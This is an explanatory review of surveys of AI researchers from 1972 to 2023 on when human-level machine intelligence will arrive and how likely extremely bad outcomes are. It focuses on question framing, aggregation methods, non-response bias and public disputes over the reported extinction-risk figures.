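# Surveying AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive and what it risks

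## Earlier polls of AI experts and the case for a better one

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of AI, sent to researchers who have published in the field's leading conferences and journals. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main questions are when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, and how likely the outcome is to be very bad for humanity.

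AI researchers are an obvious group to ask because they know the methods and see up close how fast the field is progressing. But they are trained to build systems rather than to forecast, and the date also depends on things like investment and regulation, which they may understand no better than anyone else. Readers of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a post in an online reading group that Grace ran, debated this. One compared AI researchers to bakers, whose skill with cakes does not make them good at predicting the future of the cake industry, and thought that someone with a background in forecasting would do better. Another replied that nobody seems to be good at predicting this sort of thing, and that a general forecaster who did not know the subject would do even worse.

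A probability forecast over years gives the chance that an event will have happened by each of several dates, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Pollsters can ask for the year by which the event reaches a given probability (a fixed-probabilities question, such as "by what year is there a 50% chance?") or for its probability by a given year (a fixed-years question, such as "how likely is it by 2050?"). They usually summarize the answers with the median, which is the middle answer when all are sorted. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000, the median is 2040, but the one answer of 3000 raises the mean to 2233.

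Two kinds of error matter most here. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter. For example, patients accept an operation more readily when the surgeon mentions 90% survival than when the surgeon mentions 10% mortality. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. A survey about overwork, for example, can miss the busiest staff because they have no time to fill it in.

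### Small polls, mostly at conferences

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. His poll is the oldest listed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Most guessed 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, and almost nobody chose ten or fewer. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

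In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, Baum and two colleagues polled 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the branch of the field that aims directly at human-like general ability. The median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, was 2040. For Nobel-level research it was 2045. The typical answer had moved from after 2056, if ever, to the 2040s. The questions were worded differently, but the shift more likely came from polling a different group of people.

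In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom used a fixed-probabilities question at another conference, in Oxford, and got 35 answers, a response rate of 41%. The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to run a larger poll. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in a short online form. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of big claims for the field. The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, on AGI and its risks. The third group was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth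 was the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This is a looser standard than the ESPAI's later definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's definition allows a machine that fails at many professions, only matches a typical human at the rest, and costs more than human workers. They later conceded that they should have specified what they meant by "most", since "most professions" and "the professions most people work in" are different things. AI Impacts changed the definition for its own survey partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

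The table gives the median years for Müller and Bostrom's version. The last column shows the average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run effect, described on the form as existential catastrophe.

| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
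| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summed up the results as an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after that. The median respondent gave 10% for within two years of human-level AI and 75% for within 30 years.

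The bottom row should be read with care, because 115 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, including 72 from the AGI group. People in that group believe that general AI is a sensible thing to work on now. They were the most likely to respond and gave the earliest dates at the 50% and 90% marks. The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups each gave 2048 or 2050. On risk, the two conference groups gave 18% and 24%, and the two more technical groups gave 6% and 8%. The third and fourth rows, which rest on 55 answers, are the better guide to what mainstream AI researchers thought in 2013. Fewer than 170 people took part, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

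Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers before calculating the averages, which can only make the dates earlier. Seven respondents chose "never" for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. Even so, the overall mean for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people entered very late years.

Non-response may also have biased the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called the survey a waste of time. If many sceptics felt as he did, the survey's dates would be too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The two from the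 most-cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues, and the third gave a date between the median and the mean of the philosophy group. These replies show no sign of hidden scepticism, but three are too few to draw a conclusion from, and people who answer a second request may have little in common with someone like Dreyfus.

The wording may also have influenced the results. Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" to avoid associating the questionnaire with a camp. But their invitation to the most-cited authors named the book for which Bostrom wanted the data, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They also deliberately opened with a question about which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, so that respondents would think about what that goal involves before naming a year.

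Little of this was mentioned when the numbers were cited in public debate. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began its argument with the poll of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", which 29 people had answered, and reported that they strongly expected such machines this century.

A different kind of question implied a far later date. The economist Robin Hanson had been asking researchers how far their own subfield of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance left to human level. Most said 10% or less, and 5% was a common answer. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human level would take about 200 years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out the mismatch with polls that asked for a date. Hanson's mini-survey was informal and his calculation assumes steady progress, so 200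 years is not obviously the better estimate. But if experts' answers can imply either 2040 or the 23rd century depending on the question, a date from any one question is weak evidence.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He objected to Bostrom's reliance on Müller and Bostrom's poll and offered one of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent it in March to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked a single question, "When do you think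 we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) answered. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of the experts considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main objection was that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. So was Bostrom, who thought the dates in his own poll were too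 early. Dafoe and Russell argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still call for work now, and gave climate change as an example. They added that Etzioni could equally have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

They were right on the central point, since asking people about dates cannot show what they think about danger. The two sets of dates are also compatible. Etzioni's 25 years ended in 2041. Among the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median year for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, and they gave only a 50% chance of AI going far beyond human level in the 30 years after that. Most people with those views would have chosen Etzioni's third option, more than 25 years.

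That answer option also covered much too wide a range of views. One Fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." The survey counted that Fellow's answer and Russell's as the same. It would also have counted two people as giving the same answer if one thought superintelligence 40% likely by 2041 and the other thought it 1% likely, because the form had no place for probabilities.

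Dafoe and Russell's own "more than half", though, was about 15 of 29 people, and they chose the 15% threshold themselves. On average, the same group gave a 60% chance to a good or extremely good outcome. Their answers support the claim that many leading researchers saw a serious risk, but not that most expected harm. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted a Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that the article had contributed unique data. He granted in Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The remaining disagreement was about urgency, which neither poll could have settled.

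### What AI Impacts proposed

By then Grace had been calling for a better poll for two years. In the reading-group post of September 2014, she listed possible research projects, including another survey of AI scientists "with more respondents and a higher response rate than the best current survey". She thought the best current survey was probably Müller and Bostrom's. The new one would cover when AGI would arrive, how fast it would then improve, and what it would do to society. Some of the projects on her list came from Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but she did not mark which. Muehlhauser suspected that polls of this kind oversampled optimists. To estimate roughly how much that could matter, Grace compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers in a collection of public predictions. The AGI researchers looked like the more optimistic half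 of the field, and she estimated that the bias could shift the median by up to a few decades.

Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts that same year. It grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes, and they turned it towards AI when they saw how little research there was on a subject that so many decisions depended on. It was very small. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced two grants, of $8,700 and $49,310, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The public summary of the larger grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, covers work on the brain's computing power and on sudden jumps in technological progress, but does not mention a survey.

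AI Impacts' own project lists from 2015 also left out the survey it went on to run, though two of them included narrower studies. *List of multipolar research projects*, which followed a workshop on 26 January 2015 about futures with many competing AI systems, included a survey of experts on whether AI would emerge from the military, business or academia, and on how large the successful project would be. In *Research topic*, the first of a series on forecasting AI, the staff proposed interviewing AI researchers, possibly with a structured questionnaire, about how much of the progress they had seen came from better hardware and how much from better software. They guessed that this would take 20 hours and rated its value at 7 out of 10. They gave a 9 to rebuilding a 1980s AI benchmark with modern methods on 1980s machines, which they guessed would take 2,000 hours. A third list, *Possible Empirical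 Investigations*, dated 25 February 2015, has no survey in it but refers readers to Muehlhauser's list and one by the Future of Life Institute.

AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) again recommends interviews rather than a survey, and it explains most clearly why the group wants to talk to researchers at all. Researchers can explain what problems people in the field are trying to solve and how much hardware seems to matter. They can bring practical experience to questions that outsiders argue about in the abstract, such as whether current techniques are anywhere near general intelligence. Their opinions may also be relevant in themselves, as a fact about the community building the technology, even if they are not good forecasters.

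The bigger project was already done when that list appeared in April 2018. AI Impacts had surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, and Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, including Dafoe, had published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

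## The 2016 survey and its 2019 follow-up

Earlier pollsters had mostly asked whoever came to a particular meeting. Grace's team decided in advance to survey everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) answered. The team tried to keep people with strong opinions from dominating the results by making the survey confidential and short (about 12 minutes), offering payment for completing it, and not mentioning its topic in the invitation. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random subset of the questions, so most of the results are based on far fewer than 352 answers.

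They also looked up 399 authors who had not answered, and described their differences from respondents as small. That is fair for region but less so for seniority. Non-respondents had 4,528 citations on average, against 2,741 for respondents, and had spent 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. These differences probably did not shift the forecasts much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected HLMI. But this check can't detect differences of opinion unrelated to a person's career.

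### Two questions about nearly the same event

The main question was about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. They were also to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

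A smaller group got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. The survey defined FAOL as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

The two dates should be close together. Every job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little earlier, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

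### From answers to an aggregate forecast

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half got fixed-probabilities questions and gave the number of years until the event was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got fixed-years questions and gave the probability that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last interval was 40 years because of a typo, which the team acknowledges on AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

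Three points leave gaps, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers fix the curve, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. When the shape is 2, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) e^(−t/θ)

For each person, they chose the shape and scale by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. The aggregate forecast for any year is the plain average of everyone's curves in that year, and the headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

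Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana gets the fixed-probabilities version and answers 5, 17 and 39 years. Ben gets the fixed-years version and answers 2% within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 19% within 40. A curve with shape 2 and scale 10 comes within one percentage point of each of Ana's answers, and a curve with shape 2 and scale 50 does the same for Ben's.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
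|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2% | 14% |
| 20 | 59% | 6% | 33% |
| 34 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 40 | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| 84 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

Ana's curve reaches 50% after 17 years and Ben's after 84. The midpoint is about 50 years, but the aggregate forecast reaches 50% after 34 because the procedure averages probabilities rather than dates. Ben never gave a year for a 50% chance, so his 84 years come from the assumed shape of the curve beyond his last answer. Critics later objected to both the gamma fit and the averaging.

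### The dates

The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). For FAOL, it gave a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). Some publications give 2136 instead of 2138. Grace and colleagues rounded 122 years to 120 in their abstract, which gives 2136. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the later surveys, gives 2136 in the main text and 2138 in an appendix. The better figure is 2138 because it isn't rounded. The FAOL forecast is based on 97 responses, compared with 259 for HLMI.

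Another date for HLMI, 2057, is the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, calculated without curves. Grace and colleagues compared it with the results of a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, where the median answers to a very similar question were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Machine learning researchers' views on timing therefore do not seem to have been unusual for the wider field.

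Respondents disagreed a great deal, and the biggest difference Grace and colleagues found was by region. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America, within 74 years. North Americans' forecasts were still nearly three times as long after allowing for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question. The gap almost disappeared for truck driving, the job on the list expected to be automated soonest, which the Asian group put at 10.2 years and the North American group at 10.6. Grace and colleagues did not explain the regional gap. The 2061 date depends partly on who publishes at the two conferences, and would have been earlier with more authors from Asia.

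Respondents also seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts, more than half thought their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

Each respondent also forecast when four specific milestones, out of a total of 32, would be "feasible". A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. In 2025, Grace and colleagues referred to 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. That number almost certainly comes from a chart in the original paper, which shows only the milestones that a short label could describe accurately. An earlier version of the 2025 paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), confirms that the 2016 survey included all 32.

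Respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. The table gives the aggregate 50% dates for some of them.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 | 2024 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 | 2027 |
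| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2059 |

Respondents expected machines to do research mathematics only about two years before HLMI, and saw it as close to the hardest thing a machine could do.

### The two framing effects

The 77-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is hard to explain as a real difference between the events. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The table gives the median answers from AI Impacts, with years until a given probability on the left and the probability within a given time on the right.

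| | 10% | 50% | 90% | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

People who thought about tasks put the 50% date 40 years away, and people who thought about occupations put it 90 years away. On the fixed-years form, the estimated chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

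One possible cause is the order of the questions. People in the occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that. They had this very hard case fresh in their minds when they reached the FAOL question, while people in the HLMI group were not asked about specific jobs first.

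Grace and colleagues suggested several other causes in 2024. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disruption. The word "occupations" may also have made people think of physical work in a way that "tasks" did not. Or respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite being told to consider feasibility.

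Disruption can't be the main reason for the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, disruption would need a 99.9% chance of happening within 20 years to cut the event's chance in that time from 10% to 0.01%. Physical work can't be the whole reason either, because the gap also appears for AI researchers, who work mostly at a computer. The median respondent expected machines to be able to do that job in 50 years, ten years later than the median for every task. Having to name one of the last jobs to be automated can't explain this answer, because that question came later. Two better explanations remain for at least this part of the gap. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not, or respondents may have been forecasting adoption. In 2025 Grace and colleagues still wrote that they did not know the cause.

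The second effect is easier to see because it appears within a single question. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 40, but when they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. For surgeons, the 50% point was 30 years away under one wording and 50 years away under the other. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the tasks and occupations, and had seen it earlier in trials on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

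They did not test why this happens. One possible reason is that asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it eventually will be, while a sceptic given three fixed years can enter 0% for each. Psychologists who study forecasting had already documented the effect but could not say which form gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally. The 2061 date is therefore a compromise between the two groups' differing answers.

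### How good or bad the outcome would be

Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad (such as human extinction). These add up to 80% because each is a separate median.

Grace found it striking that people who build the technology gave a 5% chance of something like extinction, but warned on the results page that the answer might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities". People who don't often deal with rare events may write 5% when they mean only that something is unlikely but possible.

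Respondents did not generally expect a sudden leap after HLMI. They gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, the same as Müller and Bostrom had found for a similar question. The median for within 30 years was 50%, compared with 75% in the older poll.

Their answers on safety research were mixed. The survey included Stuart Russell's summary of the danger that a highly capable system will pursue a goal that does not quite match what people want. About 70% thought this described at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it more valuable. For safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and 12% wanted it to have less. AI Impacts described these results as broad support for the premises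 and conclusions of AI safety arguments. The answers do show support for the premises, but most respondents did not think the problem was urgent.

### Asking again in 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, ran another with new colleagues in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). Of these, 524 (20%) answered, and 296 gave usable forecasts.

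The 2019 follow-up redefined "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 target is easier, so respondents should have expected it sooner.

The 2019 survey's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues analysed the 2016 answers in the same way and got 2058, which they took as a sign that opinion was stable. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet. If respondents paid attention to it, giving nearly the same date means they had become slightly more pessimistic about progress. If they did not, 2060 is closer to a general feeling about human-level AI than to a forecast of the event in the question.

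Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the old definition. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of their HLMI forecasts with their earlier ones. The group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind. The people who replied were also not typical of the original group, as 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

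The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016. This drop is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried, because most of these respondents were judging the easier target. Their mean answer was 7%, so some of them were far more worried than the median respondent. Zhang and colleagues also combined all five outcomes into one score, from −2 for extremely bad to 2 for extremely good. The score was 0.59, against 0.52 in 2016, and that difference was not significant either.

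Zhang and colleagues also changed how they combined forecasts. They drew one curve from the median shape and median scale of the respondents' curves instead of averaging all the curves. Applied to the same 2016 answers, the new method moved the date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058 and the date for a bestselling novel from 2049 to 2059. Dates from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of the original 32 milestones, though not the same 18 as in the earlier chart, and 13 of them had earlier dates when the new method was used for both years. The forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The dates moved earlier even though a milestone now counted only once someone had achieved it and made it public, which is a stricter test than feasibility. Yet the date for human-level AI hardly moved, and respondents who expected the milestones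 early were not detectably more likely to expect human-level AI early.

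## The 2022 and 2023 surveys and the dispute over who answered

In 2022 AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition of HLMI and reused almost all of the 2016 questions, so the new forecasts can be compared with the old ones. Grace's team contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey team had the other half. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people (17%) responded between June and August.

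The next survey, in October 2023, was much bigger. The team added authors from four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial beforehand, in which the team offered payment to about 1,000 people and no payment to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

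Grace and colleagues put a first version of the 2023 results online in January 2024 and published the full account of both surveys in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They checked whether the wider pool had changed the results and found little difference. The HLMI dates forecast by authors at the two original conferences and by authors at the new venues were about three months apart.

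### Thirteen years earlier

The table gives the aggregate forecasts from all three surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI came out. The survey did not ask people why they had changed their minds, so its results can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more talk about it.

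Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within a decade, which left little room for a large shift. The forecast for proving publishable theorems was far enough away to shift a lot, but it hardly moved among people who got fixed-probabilities questions. In the same group, the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier.

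The form of the question still affected the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, the fixed-years answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities answers implied 17 years. That gap is wider than the 13-year shift since 2022. But the shift is real, because even the 34-year figure is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Grace and colleagues also tried a version of Hanson's question, asking respondents how far their own areas had come since they started working in them. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with the roughly 200 implied by Hanson's answers. The typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the estimate mostly extrapolates from a recent run of fast progress. It also concerns one area at a time, and machines can match people at recognising speech, for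 example, long before they can do every task.

### The same median, a different mean

The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then returned to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

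To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", the team added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one version at random. Every version began "What probability do you put on" and then gave one of the causes in the table.

| Cause | Time limit | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
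|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% (149 answers) | 5% (1,321 answers) | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% (162 answers) | 10% (661 answers) | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 5% (655 answers) | 14.4% | 41% |

The two rows can't both be right, because any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested two possible explanations for the discrepancy: chance, or the representativeness heuristic, which is the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it.

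Chance could still explain the difference, but this became less likely when the same order appeared in 2023 with far more respondents. The medians also exaggerate the difference. Most people choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half, and here the shares were 47% and 51%. These questions are therefore too imprecise to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one.

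Another, larger mismatch is that the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI was 16%, even though the first question told people to assume that HLMI would exist. One likely reason is that the first question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, while the second asked about only one. Some people may also have counted disempowerment as merely "bad".

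Respondents agreed more about safety research. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who thought Russell's problem of mismatched goals was less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI fell from 63% to 30%, about the same as the 31% who thought it more valuable. But most respondents did not favor slower progress. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

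### How many people answered about extinction

The 2022 results spread widely in 2023, often as the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objected that Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari were repeating a false claim. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* also criticised the survey's small sample. Of the more than 4,000 people contacted, 738 responded, and only 149 and 162 of them answered the two extinction questions.

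Grace replied to these and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that people had not skipped the questions, and that a random subset is not biased just because it is small. In 2023, 95% of all respondents answered one of the three versions.

She is right about bias, but estimates from small groups are still imprecise. With 162 people, the margin of error on a share near one half is about eight percentage points. Only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10% in 2022, so the popular claim used the highest median and left out the words about disempowerment.

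A related worry was that unconcerned people had quit the survey partway through. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished it. Grace calculated a worst case in which everyone who left or skipped the later question was among the least worried, and the medians were still 5%.

That defence does not work for 2022, when only 73% finished. Of the 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the other 179 had all answered 0%, the median would have been below 5%, the mean would have been about 11% instead of 14%, and the share giving at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, close to the 38% found in 2023. Nobody knows what the missing people thought, but worry may appear to have fallen between the two surveys partly because a larger share of people finished the second one.

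### Whether worried people were more likely to answer

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 never answered, which is a bigger problem than the few who dropped out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in January 2024, quoted researchers with very different reasons for not responding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't usually respond when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected the survey attracted junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard".

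Grace replies that most people could not have decided whether to take part based on the topic, because the invitation did not reveal it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the last of these mentioned extinction. She grants that AI safety researchers were probably more eager to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2022 she also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation and saw no clear effect on response rates, though she warns that this was not a careful experiment.

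Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Mitchell was right about seniority, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. This probably had little effect on the risk results, because 59% of these highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, though the share was 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they tended to give higher extinction risks, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's risk estimates.

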